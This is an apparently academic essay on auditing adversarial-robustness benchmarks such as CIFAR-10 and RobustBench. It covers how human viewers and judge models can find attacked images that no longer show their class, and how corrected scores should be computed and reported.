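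The audit also needs some of the 7,371 successes, because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score. AutoAttack returns these images unperturbed, so viewers check them only for wrong or doubtful labels. If they find none in 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 74 images. With a sample of 100, it could be 3%, or about 220 images, which would lower the corrected score by half a point. The auditor has to report how large the rate could be, not just that the audit found no significant problem. As Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of attacked images, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

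Invariance adversarial examples need a separate search. One easy step is to save the last perturbation APGD tried on each image where the classifier withstood the attack, and show viewers some of the perturbed images. The classifier kept its answer on these, so any that people relabel are invariance adversarial examples. Including them also keeps viewers from learning to treat visible noise as a sign that the classifier failed. However, APGD searches for changes that affect the classifier, so finding few relabelled images this way would not show that few exist.

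### Recruiting and checking viewers

SCOOTER has the most complete published procedure for recruiting viewers online. Each participant must first identify all five colour-vision plates correctly, then pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main task they rate 50 clean and 50 attacked images, drawn at random from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, along with six attention checks. Three of these are badly distorted pictures that anyone should rate as modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Failing two of the six disqualifies the participant.

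In the first experiment by Fazlija and colleagues, these checks removed 38 of the 128 people invited: 17 failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension test and five the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74. All 128 had told the recruitment service that they weren't colour-blind, so self-reports are not enough. An auditor should plan to invite about 1.7 times as many viewers as the audit needs.

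A validity audit has to ask participants what the image shows. SCOOTER instead asks them how modified it looks, on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The instruction images work just as well in a naming task, but clear photographs of known class should replace the distorted ones.

Showing each of 300 failures to five viewers requires 1,500 judgements, or 30 people if each sees 50 failures and 50 other images. SCOOTER pays £9 an hour for sessions of about 18 minutes, so 30 people would cost £81 before fees and payments to people who fail the checks. Naming ten classes may take longer than rating, but even twice that amount would be small compared with the cost of training a robust network.

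### What viewers see and answer

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, attacked ImageNet classifiers by adjusting the internal values of an image generator, which can change an object's shape or texture by any amount. This method does not guarantee that an image still shows the intended class, so five people judged every image by majority vote. Each person could answer that the image showed the intended class, showed something else, had unclear content, or showed nothing meaningful.

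These options avoid forced guessing, but the rest of the design biases viewers toward the intended class. The screen named that class, and viewers judged the clean image before its perturbed version appeared beside it. Only viewers who had accepted the clean image voted on the perturbed one. Someone who has just agreed that an image shows a volcano will probably see the volcano again in the perturbed version. This design suits a study of whether a perturbation preserved the content, but an audit should show viewers only the perturbed image.

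The judges also rejected many of the clean images. In a typical condition, they rejected 53 of 192 generated images (28%), although the classifier had already assigned all 192 the intended class. Without votes on the clean images, Dunn and colleagues would have blamed their perturbations for those rejections.

Showing viewers the stored label may also make them too lenient. The volunteer who checked ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard for Guo saw each image with its label and answered "correct", "wrong" or "unclear". Among the hidden test items with a known answer, the volunteer accepted four of 14 wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. This is what one would expect if people tend to go along with a suggested answer, but the numbers are small, and fine distinctions between classes could also explain the misses.

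For CIFAR-10, the auditor can give the viewer a form that lists the ten classes and hides both the stored label and the classifier's answer. The form also needs "none of these", for a clear picture of something outside the list, and "unclear", for a picture the viewer can't make out. A confidence rating separates convincing pictures from those the viewer guessed at. Larson and Leach judged 10.5% of the labels wrong in RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. About half of the mislabeled documents fitted no category, so a form that listed only the categories would have forced a false answer.

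A form listing all 1,000 ImageNet classes isn't practical. Guo's method for judge models could also work for people. It uses a short list, in random order, containing the stored label and up to four alternatives proposed by three different classifiers, each with a definition. The viewer should not be told which option is the stored label. The short list still limits the answers people can give, so it needs a "none of these" option even more than the CIFAR-10 list does.

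Each viewer should see the images in a different random order and never see two versions of the same one. The clean versions of the attacked images are the most useful controls, but they have to be judged by viewers who haven't seen the attacked versions. Clear photographs test whether viewers can name the classes, and a few heavily blurred ones test whether they use "unclear". Guo's volunteer also saw 20 items a second time, each at least 50 places after the first, and gave the same answer on all 12 that drew a definite answer both times. The software should enlarge every picture the same way, preferably by turning each pixel into a square block, because smooth enlargement would blur the perturbation.

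### Fixing the rules beforehand

The auditor should write down the agreement rule before anyone sees an answer, since the choice can change the result a good deal. With five viewers, the obvious candidates for a valid image are a simple majority for the stored label and four votes out of five. The table gives the share of images that would pass each rule, assuming that viewers answer independently:

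| Chance that one viewer gives the stored label | At least three of five | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

The majority rule accepts half of the images that divide people evenly between the stored label and another answer. The stricter rule rejects most of those but also rejects a quarter of the images that 80% of people would label correctly. A reasonable compromise is to send images with two, three or four votes to more viewers, provided that the plan includes this step from the start.

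Class definitions need the same treatment. RVL-CDIP had no class definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after reading 16,000 documents and kept revising them over the two years that seven students spent checking the rest. A senior reviewer rechecked every document marked "no" or "unsure" and a sample of those marked "yes". Most audits lack the resources for that, but a pilot on images outside the sample will reveal the common disputes, such as whether a pickup counts as a truck.

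Even a large, careful sample can give a figure that is too low. Larson and an earlier team estimated an error rate of 8.1% from 1,000 training documents in each category. The full review found 9.0% by the same definition, and sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that some errors, such as inconsistent labels on press releases, become visible only after someone has read much of a category.

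### A worked audit

Suppose viewers judge 83 of the 300 sampled failures invalid. That is 27.7%, the same share as in the 2024 human study. With p̂ = 83/300, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the 95% range is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which gives 22.9% to 33.0%. Applied to all 2,629 failures, this means between 602 and 867 invalid images. If the auditor removes that many from the test set, the corrected score is between

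$$\frac{7371}{10000-602}=78.4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{7371}{10000-867}=80.7\%$$

Thirty viewers are enough to estimate the corrected score to within a little over one percentage point either way. The uncorrected score is 73.71%. This range accounts only for sampling error, not for the effect of a different agreement rule or of careless viewers.

Separating the two groups of failures helps show how many images the attack made invalid. Suppose 13 of the 83 come from the 72 images that the network misclassified when clean, and 70 come from the 228 that an attack broke. Then about 114 of the estimated 727 invalid images were never perturbed. Suppose also that the control viewers reject the clean versions of 15 of the 70. Then the attack made the other 55 invalid, which is 24% of the 228, or about 480 images in the whole test set. These figures are invented, and the equivalent ones for the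 2024 study can't be calculated from its published averages.

A sample of 300 failures from each network is too small to rank the top models. The second-placed network would overtake the leader if the invalid share of its failures were 2.2 points higher than the leader's, but the margin of error on that difference would be nearly seven points. Detecting a 2.2-point difference would take about 1,500 failures from each network, more than half of its total. The same viewers would have to judge both sets without knowing which network each image came from.

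### Vision-language models as judges

A judge model, a vision-language model used in place of a human viewer, could check every failure in an afternoon. Guo tested two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a label as wrong only when both rejected it. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges flag.

| Images | Wrong labels | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
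|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11.0% | 7.5% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet images that eight classifiers get wrong | 50.7% | 40.3% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet images kept by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 49.0% | 39.3% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-Hard, the part from ImageNet | 32% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The ground truth is ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling, for the first four rows and the volunteer's judgments for ImageNet-A. On the second and third rows combined, the judges had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68. ReaL, the earlier human relabelling, scored 0.68 and 0.81 on the same images, so the judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. On ImageNet-A, the judges found only one of the 14 labels the volunteer had marked wrong.

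If the auditor knows how often a judge errs, a simple correction recovers the true rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of valid images that the judge leaves unflagged. If a share π of the images is invalid, the judge flags

$$p=\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

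Guo's figures for the combined set imply a specificity of about 0.89, or a false-positive rate of 0.11. Suppose the judges flag 30% of a benchmark. With a sensitivity of 0.68, the estimated share of invalid images is 0.19/0.57, or 33%. With the sensitivity of 0.40 measured on ImageNet-Hard, it is 0.19/0.29, or 66%. With 0.07, the denominator is negative, so the formula gives an impossible negative share. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which earlier test the auditor trusts for the sensitivity.

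Guo encountered this problem with real data. In a sample of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet pictures, the true rate was 32.4%. The estimate corrected with error rates from the random images was also 32.4%. Using error rates from the two sets of difficult images, which might seem the better match, gave estimates of 5.8% and 14.1%. For the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet, the corrected estimates ranged from 32% to 72%.

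Human viewers' answers need the same correction. The volunteer judged 41% of the labels in that part to be wrong, but missed four of the 14 errors used as test items. Correcting for those misses raises the estimate to 57%, with a range from 40% to 90% because 14 test items are too few to measure a miss rate precisely. An audit that plans to correct its viewers' answers needs several times as many test items.

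None of these judges was tested on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 gave 1,160 correct answers. Even if all of those were on the 1,902 valid images, its specificity was only 61%, so as the only judge it would have rejected at least 39% of the valid images. Current models are far better at reading images, but an auditor would have to measure how much better they are on attacked ones.

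Guo's scoring rule also needs to change for an attacked benchmark, where an image that nobody can make out is invalid. The rule counts an image as correctly labelled if the judges disagree or can't decide, which is sensible when looking for label errors in ordinary photographs. But Bartoldson and colleagues classed 61% of their invalid images as ambiguous, so a judge that passed every unclear image could miss most of the invalid ones.

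A safer use of a judge model is to let it sort the images and let people supply the answer. Suppose it flags 789 of the 2,629 failures. Viewers check 150 flagged images, of which 108 are invalid, and 150 unflagged ones, of which 13 are. The estimate is

$$789\times\frac{108}{150}+1840\times\frac{13}{150}\approx 728$$

This estimate needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy, because people have checked both groups. It also reduces the margin of error on the invalid share to 3.8 percentage points, from about 5.1 with a simple random sample of 300 images. A simple random sample would need about 530 images to match that. If the judge is poor, the estimate is still sound, but the gain in precision is smaller.

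### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for wrong labels with an ordinary classifier and no human answers. It is the method behind the label-error counts that Northcutt and colleagues sent to crowd workers. The auditor divides the dataset into parts and trains a network on all but one of them, then uses it to predict the part left out, and repeats this until every image has a prediction from a network that never trained on it. Each class j then gets its own threshold,

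$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

where X_j is the set of images labelled j and p̂_j(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class j. The threshold is the network's average confidence in class j on images that carry that label. If it is 0.80 for dogs, and an image labelled "cat" gets a dog probability of 0.85, the method counts that image as a probable dog. The separate thresholds allow for classes on which the network is generally unsure.

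The method works when mistakes are rare or scattered, but fails when they follow a pattern that the network can learn, as Larson and Leach found in RVL-CDIP. Their reviewers judged 31% of the "letter" labels wrong, and 84% of the letters they could relabel were memos. A network trained on those labels learns to call many memos "letters". It then confidently predicts "letter" for a mislabeled memo in the held-out part, so the method doesn't flag the wrong label. Holding documents out of training doesn't help, because the training and test sets contain the same confusion. Larson and Leach concluded that only human review could establish the error rate, which was 10.5%, or 11.5% including the documents that stayed unresolved.

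CIFAR-10's labels are much cleaner, so confident learning is a reasonable way to find label errors among the clean test images, but those errors can explain at most about 80 of the leading network's 2,629 failures. The method doesn't work on the attacked images. An attack succeeds by making a network score another class above the stored label, and confident learning treats that as evidence that the label is wrong. If it used the attacked network's predictions, it could flag a clear image of a horse just because the attack had worked.

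### The label-swap audit

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, start from a network that has already memorised its wrong labels. Such a network confidently calls a mislabelled cat a dog, so its loss and its predictions give no warning. Li and colleagues look at the gradient, the list of changes to the network's weights that would make it fit the image better. Memorising the label makes the gradient small but leaves its pattern mostly intact, so they remove the size:

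$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1}$$

Here g_i(y) is the gradient for image i with label y, limited to certain weights in the last four blocks of the network. The result q records which weights would change most. The auditor averages it over all the images labelled c to get a typical pattern μ_c for that class, and measures how well an image fits a label by

$$m_i(y)=\cos\big(q_i(y),\mu_y\big)-\max_{c\neq y}\cos\big(q_i(y),\mu_c\big)$$

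The cosine is 1 for identical patterns and lower for less similar ones. The audit finds the other class with the closest pattern, relabels the image as that class and computes m again. If the new label fits better than the old one, the audit flags the image. An image of a cat labelled "dog" has the content of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so it matches neither class well until the audit relabels it "cat".

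The label-swap audit separates wrong labels from right ones well. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 training sets in which 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong. They trained networks until the predictions matched nearly all the wrong labels and differed from the given labels on at most 1.9% of images. The number of images the audit flagged was 54% to 96% of the number of wrong labels, so the count is a lower bound on the number of errors. At least 93% of the flags were correct. Auditing 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds.

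Confident learning needed four more training runs and about 23 minutes. On average, it flagged 93% as many images as there were wrong labels, compared with 74% for the label-swap audit, but it raised more false alarms (a precision of 0.85 against 0.94). When Li and colleagues systematically moved labels to a similar class, as in RVL-CDIP, the label-swap audit did better, with a precision on CIFAR-100 of 0.95 against 0.56 for confident learning.

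The audit's main weakness for a robustness benchmark is that it misses most label errors on confusing images. In a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from single annotators, it found 39% of the errors on images that at least 90% of people read correctly, but only 11% to 18% of the errors on the rest. It may also be less precise on a cleaner dataset. It flagged 0.2% of CIFAR-10 training images when no errors had been added. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images with 80 wrong labels would produce about 20 false alarms. If the audit found 39% of the wrong labels, it would flag about 31 correctly, for a precision near 60%.

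The label-swap audit also checks only labels that the network was trained on, and nobody should train a competing classifier on the test set. An auditor could train a separate network on the test images just for the audit, but Li and colleagues didn't try this. They didn't try the audit on attacked images either, whose perturbations are built from a network's gradients and might well disturb the pattern that the audit relies on.

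### Why a robust classifier cannot referee

A second robust classifier may seem like a substitute for the viewers, since its features are closer to the ones people use. If it also rejects an image's stored label, the image may be invalid.

Robust classifiers share many of their mistakes. Perturbations made for one network often fool a similar one, as happened with the neural ODE entry on RobustBench. When the referee rejects the stored label, the perturbation may have changed what the image shows, or it may have fooled the referee too. Suppose a referee rejects the label on 90% of the 727 invalid images and, because the attack also fools it, on half of the 1,902 valid ones. It then flags about 1,605 images, of which only 654, or 41%, are invalid.

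Agreement between classifiers can't establish whether an image is invalid. If a second network gave a deceptive image the same answer as the attacked network and most of the people, it would be right about the picture. But two robust networks can also agree on a wrong answer that no person would give. The networks' outputs would look the same either way, so only people's answers can tell the two cases apart.

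A referee can also be too insensitive to changes in an image. The certified MNIST classifier would have passed as valid nearly all of the digits that people relabelled. Adversarial training also leaves classifiers more sensitive to some changes than ordinary training does. When Dunn and colleagues altered only the coarse features of an image, such as an object's shape, the changes needed to produce a chosen wrong answer were about a third as large for the two adversarially trained classifiers as for the two ordinary ones.

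In principle, an auditor could measure the referee's error rates against human answers and apply the correction for an imperfect judge. But an attack carries over more easily between similar networks, so the referee's error rates would differ for each model on the leaderboard, and each model would need its own human study. Without those studies, the audit would not count the mistakes that a model shares with the referee, and the models most like the referee would gain the most.

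## What to do with invalid images once they are found

Once viewers have picked out the invalid images, an evaluator can drop them, score them differently, or change the attack to make fewer of them. Each choice changes what the score measures.

### Dropping the images

Dropping the affected images requires no work beyond the audit. Bartoldson and colleagues propose a revised benchmark in which evaluators remove images from the CIFAR-10 test set if AutoAttack can make them invalid. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

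The higher score is only as reliable as the judgements about which images are invalid. An evaluator who removed 727 of the failures at random would also get 79.49%, because the calculation depends only on how many failures are removed.

The list also depends on which network was attacked. An image of a horse may turn into a dog in an attack on one network but remain a horse in an attack on another. Using the leader's list for every model would favour the leader, because the list contains only images that the leader failed on. The second-placed network gets 7,310 images right at its best known score. Suppose 100 of those are on the list, although nobody has shown that they become invalid when the second network is attacked. Excluding the listed images would give that network a score of 7,210 out of 9,273, or 77.75%, and widen its gap to the leader from 0.61 to 1.74 points.

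Auditing each network separately avoids this, but then each network has a different test set, and those whose attacks produce more invalid images have more of the difficult images removed. For a direct comparison, evaluators could drop every image that is invalid for any of the networks. This requires a human study of each network and leaves a smaller test set.

One shared list works for images that were invalid before any attack, such as the roughly 80 CIFAR-10 images whose labels disagree with the most common human vote. But strict checking can remove most of a hard benchmark. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only those showing just the labelled class according to two human relabellings. This left 444 images, or 8%. Classifiers not used in the selection reached 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, so the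 remaining images were still hard.

### Replacing the label

For a deceptive image, an evaluator can replace the stored label with the one viewers chose. In the 2024 study, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer on about 284 of the 727 invalid images. Counting those as correct and dropping the other 443 gives

$$\frac{7371+284}{10000-443}\approx 80.1\%$$

This score measures agreement with people, which is arguably what a user of the classifier cares about, but it is still too generous. AutoAttack searches for an image that the network classifies differently from the stored label, and it stops when it finds one. A fair attack on a relabelled benchmark would search for images that the network classifies differently from viewers, so it would need viewers' answers during the search. It would also have to find images to which people give a new label while the network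 keeps the stored one.

### Accepting several labels

Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so a corrected benchmark often needs a set of accepted answers. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, using the objects that ReImageNet's annotators had found in each picture. Lenient scoring adds those objects to the answers the benchmark already accepts. Strict scoring accepts only those objects, and leaves out pictures that contain nothing from any ImageNet class. The results for the best model were:

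| Scoring | Images | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Change, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% | 8.0 points (7.2 to 8.7) |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 point (−0.2 to 2.2) |

Lenient scoring can only raise accuracy, because it adds accepted answers and removes none. Here it turned about 440 errors into successes. Strict scoring turned about as many errors (26% of errors) into successes, but it also took away about 400 successes (13% of successes) in which the model had named a class that the annotators couldn't find in the image. Those 400 images account for nearly all of the difference between the 8-point gain under lenient scoring and the 1-point gain under strict scoring.

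Strict scoring leaves out the 697 pictures in which annotators found no ImageNet object. The two original accuracies imply that the model gave an accepted answer on about half of them. Either the model had learned the dataset's labelling mistakes or the annotators missed some objects. If they missed many, strict scoring is too harsh, so Guo reports both results.

The models' ranking changed less than their accuracy. Under strict scoring, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 3.5% of model pairs swapped order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

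Correcting the answers can still change a broader conclusion. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on a hard test and the accuracy predicted from its results on ordinary images. For 22 image–text models, corrected answers moved it from −3.7 to +2.1 points on ImageNet-Hard as a whole. Many of those corrections came from judge models working with candidate answers partly supplied by another image–text model, so the corrections may favour image–text models. On the half that people had relabelled, effective robustness rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

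Lenient scoring suits a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, but not a deceptive image. If a perturbed image of a horse now looks like a dog and the benchmark accepts both labels, a network gets credit whether it predicts "horse" or "dog".

### Scoring against the spread of human votes

Some attacked images divide viewers, and any single label then hides the disagreement. An evaluator could instead give an answer credit in proportion to the votes for it:

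$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{f(x'_i)}(x'_i)}{\max_c p_c(x'_i)}$$

Here p_c is the share of viewers who chose class c, and f is the classifier's answer. If 60% of viewers see a frog and 40% see a deer, the answer "frog" scores 1 and "deer" scores 0.67. If viewers are evenly split between cat and dog, either answer scores 1.

Scoring against the spread of people's answers would give nearly full credit to any answer when an image is so blurred that people guess at random. Viewers therefore need an "unclear" option, and images that most of them mark as unclear have to be dropped. VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, has a simpler rule. It collects ten human answers per question and, as Guo describes it, a model fails only if fewer than three people gave its answer. For 19% of a sample of 50,000 of its questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer, so scoring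 against that answer alone would often penalise a reasonable reply.

CIFAR-10H has about 50 votes per image, but only for clean images. Collecting 50 votes on each of the leading network's 1,997 altered images would take about 100,000 votes. At the pay rate and answering speed in the SCOOTER study of attacked images, this would cost roughly £2,700 per model before fees.

Any score based on agreement with people needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other. Reznik and colleagues found that 17 robust ImageNet models matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on images designed to make other models disagree. People matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same images, so the models were 14 points below human agreement, although they were 33 points below a perfect score.

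### Constraining the attack

Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images. Addepalli and colleagues tried something close to this for training. Their attack looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$L_{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)$$

The first term rewards the attack for fooling the classifier, and the second penalises it for moving far from the clean image, as measured by LPIPS, a learned metric of visual similarity. They consider the best λ to be the smallest one that preserves the class on a majority of images, so some invalid images will remain.

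Their gradient-free tests at 16/255 used Square and Ray-S, which need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image and are therefore too slow for training. The comparison below is with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the leading earlier method that used no extra training data, on the same type of CIFAR-10 network:

| Test | AWP | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.36% | 85.32% |
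| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 56.17% | 58.04% |
| Square and Ray-S, 16/255 | 30.87% | 35.31% |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 23.11% | 26.57% |

On the new network at 16/255, AutoAttack breaks 8.7% more of the test images than the gradient-free attacks do. Some of these extra images may no longer show their class, while others may be valid images that the gradient-free attacks couldn't break. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many are of each kind, and the 35.31% robust accuracy measured with the gradient-free attacks may be too high because those attacks were too weak.

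The LPIPS penalty also seems to contribute little to the gain at 16/255. Without it, accuracy under Square fell only from 36.93% to 36.68%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell more, from 85.32% to 83.47%.

No perceptual metric can guarantee validity unless it already solves the classification task. A metric like LPIPS uses a neural network that misses some changes people notice, and an attack optimized to keep the penalty low may find those changes. Computing LPIPS with a robust network helps, but that network may make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers being tested.

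A less ambitious approach is to check that people can still recognise images after an attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for the GeometricMasksV2 attack on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Six people averaged more than 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, with 25 images per level. This is good evidence that the attack is fair on average at the one setting tested, but it doesn't show that every image is valid.

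### Smaller budgets and budgets for each image

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends using the largest perturbation budget that still preserves classes, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible. By that standard, 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and the obvious remedy is to reduce the budget.

Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets. The last row below is for their own method, Salient Information Preserving training, which leaves the most important pixels unperturbed during training. All three networks are WideResNets:

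| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| Salient Information Preserving | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

A budget of 2/255 is enough to show that the ordinary network is not robust. But a benchmark at 1/255 would rank the new method above standard adversarial training and hide the new method's nine-point deficit at 8/255. Most of that deficit is probably real, since viewers judged 72% of the leading network's failures valid at 8/255. Reporting accuracy at several budgets shows how the ranking changes, but it doesn't help with images that were unclear or wrongly labelled before the attack.

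Separate budgets for each image are a better fit, because some images lose their class at much smaller perturbations than others. An evaluator could attack each image at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, show each version to different viewers, and set the image's budget at the largest size at which they still name the class. This requires four times as much labelling, and an attack on a different model might change the class at a smaller size. Giving low-contrast images smaller budgets would need no viewers, but Addepalli and colleagues rely mainly on example images to show that low-contrast images lose their class sooner. The evaluator has to set the budgets before testing any model, because developers could otherwise reduce them for the images their network fails.

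### The case for a fixed rule

A defender of the present benchmark could reply that nobody promised it would match human vision perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues describe the budget as a way to propagate a labelled image's label to every nearby point. The originators of this test meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would generalise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* compares it to the fruit fly in biology and adds that "this shouldn't be primarily about human perception".

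Safety tests of language models often lack such a rule and use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that these judges fall short of human judgement and may be open to attack. A defence that filters its output much as the judge does can also score almost perfectly without being effective. An image benchmark that used a model to judge whether images are valid could have the same problems.

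Developers might also excuse too many of their own failures. According to Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, later evaluations found flaws in most heuristic defences, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. They argue for simple, reproducible objectives and shared leaderboards. On RobustBench, the second-placed network could match the leader's uncorrected score by dropping 83 of its 2,690 failures.

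There are good reasons not to let developers correct their own scores after seeing the results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks attackers to stay within the limits that a defence states, and defenders should be held to the same limits. If they claim robustness to every perturbation up to 8/255, any successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. If they mean only perturbations that preserve the image's class, they should say so in advance and give the rule for deciding which ones do.

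The fixed rule also has a weakness. Robustness within the budget, which Rando and colleagues call a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition, is necessary only if every permitted perturbation preserves the class. If a perturbation turns a horse into a dog, a network that still answers "horse" passes the test even though its answer is wrong.

The best compromise is to keep the fixed score for the official ranking and report the corrected score beside it. Guo recommends this for label errors, and Reznik and colleagues likewise suggest evaluating robustness and agreement with people separately. The developers should also publish the attacked image files, the list of excluded images and every viewer's answer, so that others can dispute each exclusion. Someone outside the team should recruit the viewers.

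Both kinds of oversight have precedents. Cinà and colleagues run AttackBench, a continuously updated public leaderboard that ranks the attacks used to test models. Croce and colleagues restricted which models could enter RobustBench because they valued reliable evaluation over openness. They admitted that this might bias the leaderboard and promised to lift the restrictions once reliable standard methods became available. Leaderboards could introduce validity in the same gradual way, by adding a second column for it now and changing the ranking only after outsiders have audited several models.

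### Invalid images in training

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of its clean original, so an invalid training image teaches the network a wrong or doubtful answer. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used in training made a horse look partly like a dog, yet training still labels it "horse". They suggest removing such images from training too, though this is only one example. People can't check the hundreds of millions of images that the best networks train on, so any correction has to be automatic.

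Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the problem as a mismatch between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a perturbation makes 10% of viewers see a deer where everyone had seen a frog. If training labels 100 such images "frog", about ten labels differ from what a random viewer would have chosen. Apart from a small sampling term, the share of wrong labels p_e in this sense is at least

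$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the average true probability of the stored labels on clean images, L limits how fast that probability changes as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are bounds on its curvature. For small ε the first term dominates, so the bound rises with the budget and with the share of doubtful images. The proof assumes the attacker uses a perfect model of the true probabilities. Also, p_e differs from the share of invalid images, because an image of a frog that 90% of people recognise is valid but still adds to p_e.

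To test the idea, Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using a robust network, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, the new network overfitted, meaning its test error rose as training went on. Neither the clean images nor images with random noise as large as 80/255 caused this. The random-noise result makes it unlikely that perturbation alone is responsible.

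One remedy is to train a robust network, then train a second on labels that mix the first network's softened predictions with the stored labels. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%. With the mixed labels, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, so the drop shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25. The test still used the original labels, so the improvement doesn't come from easier scoring. But nobody asked people what the perturbed images showed, and softer labels can reduce overfitting for reasons other than correcting wrong labels.

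Larger budgets should make the conflict worse. When Addepalli and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255 in standard adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute the drop to training images like the frog that looks partly like a deer, though some of it may reflect a harder task.

Salient Information Preserving training is meant to protect the image content directly. For CIFAR-10, Redgrave and Czajka use a robust network's gradient to find the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of the gradient's total size. They set the perturbation to zero at those values and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. This restriction applies only during training, so AutoAttack can alter any pixel value during testing.

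| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Standard adversarial | 74.39% | 28.40% |
| ResNet18 | PART | 79.99% | 34.89% |
| ResNet18 | Salient Information Preserving | 82.34% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet | Standard adversarial | 83.85% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet | PART | 78.48% | 33.84% |
| WideResNet | Salient Information Preserving | 86.07% | 36.50% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improved on the smaller network. On the larger one, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points but robust accuracy fell by 9 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell for both types of network.

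PART, an earlier method, does the opposite by weakening the perturbation outside the important regions. It reaches almost the same robust accuracy on ResNet18, so the gain there may come from training on weaker attacks in general, regardless of which pixels they change less. Redgrave and Czajka aimed to preserve useful features and didn't measure whether their training images were more often valid.

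### A reporting template

A short table is enough to report an audited score. This one uses the 2024 CIFAR-10 study as the example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and test set | WideResNet-94-16, 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Attack and budget | AutoAttack, l-infinity, 8/255 |
| Score under the fixed rule | 73.71% |
| Failures | 632 on clean images, 1,997 after an attack |
| Images the viewers checked | All 2,629 failures, no successes |
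| Viewers | Three members of the developers' team, plus GPT-4 |
| Rule for a valid image | Two of the four right, or one confident human |
| Invalid images | 727, of which 39% deceptive and 61% ambiguous |
| Invalid before the attack | No figure available |
| Score without the invalid images | 79.49% |
| Possible accuracy under valid perturbations only | 73.71% to 80.98%, if AutoAttack missed nothing |
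| Public data | A 25-image quiz, with more on request |
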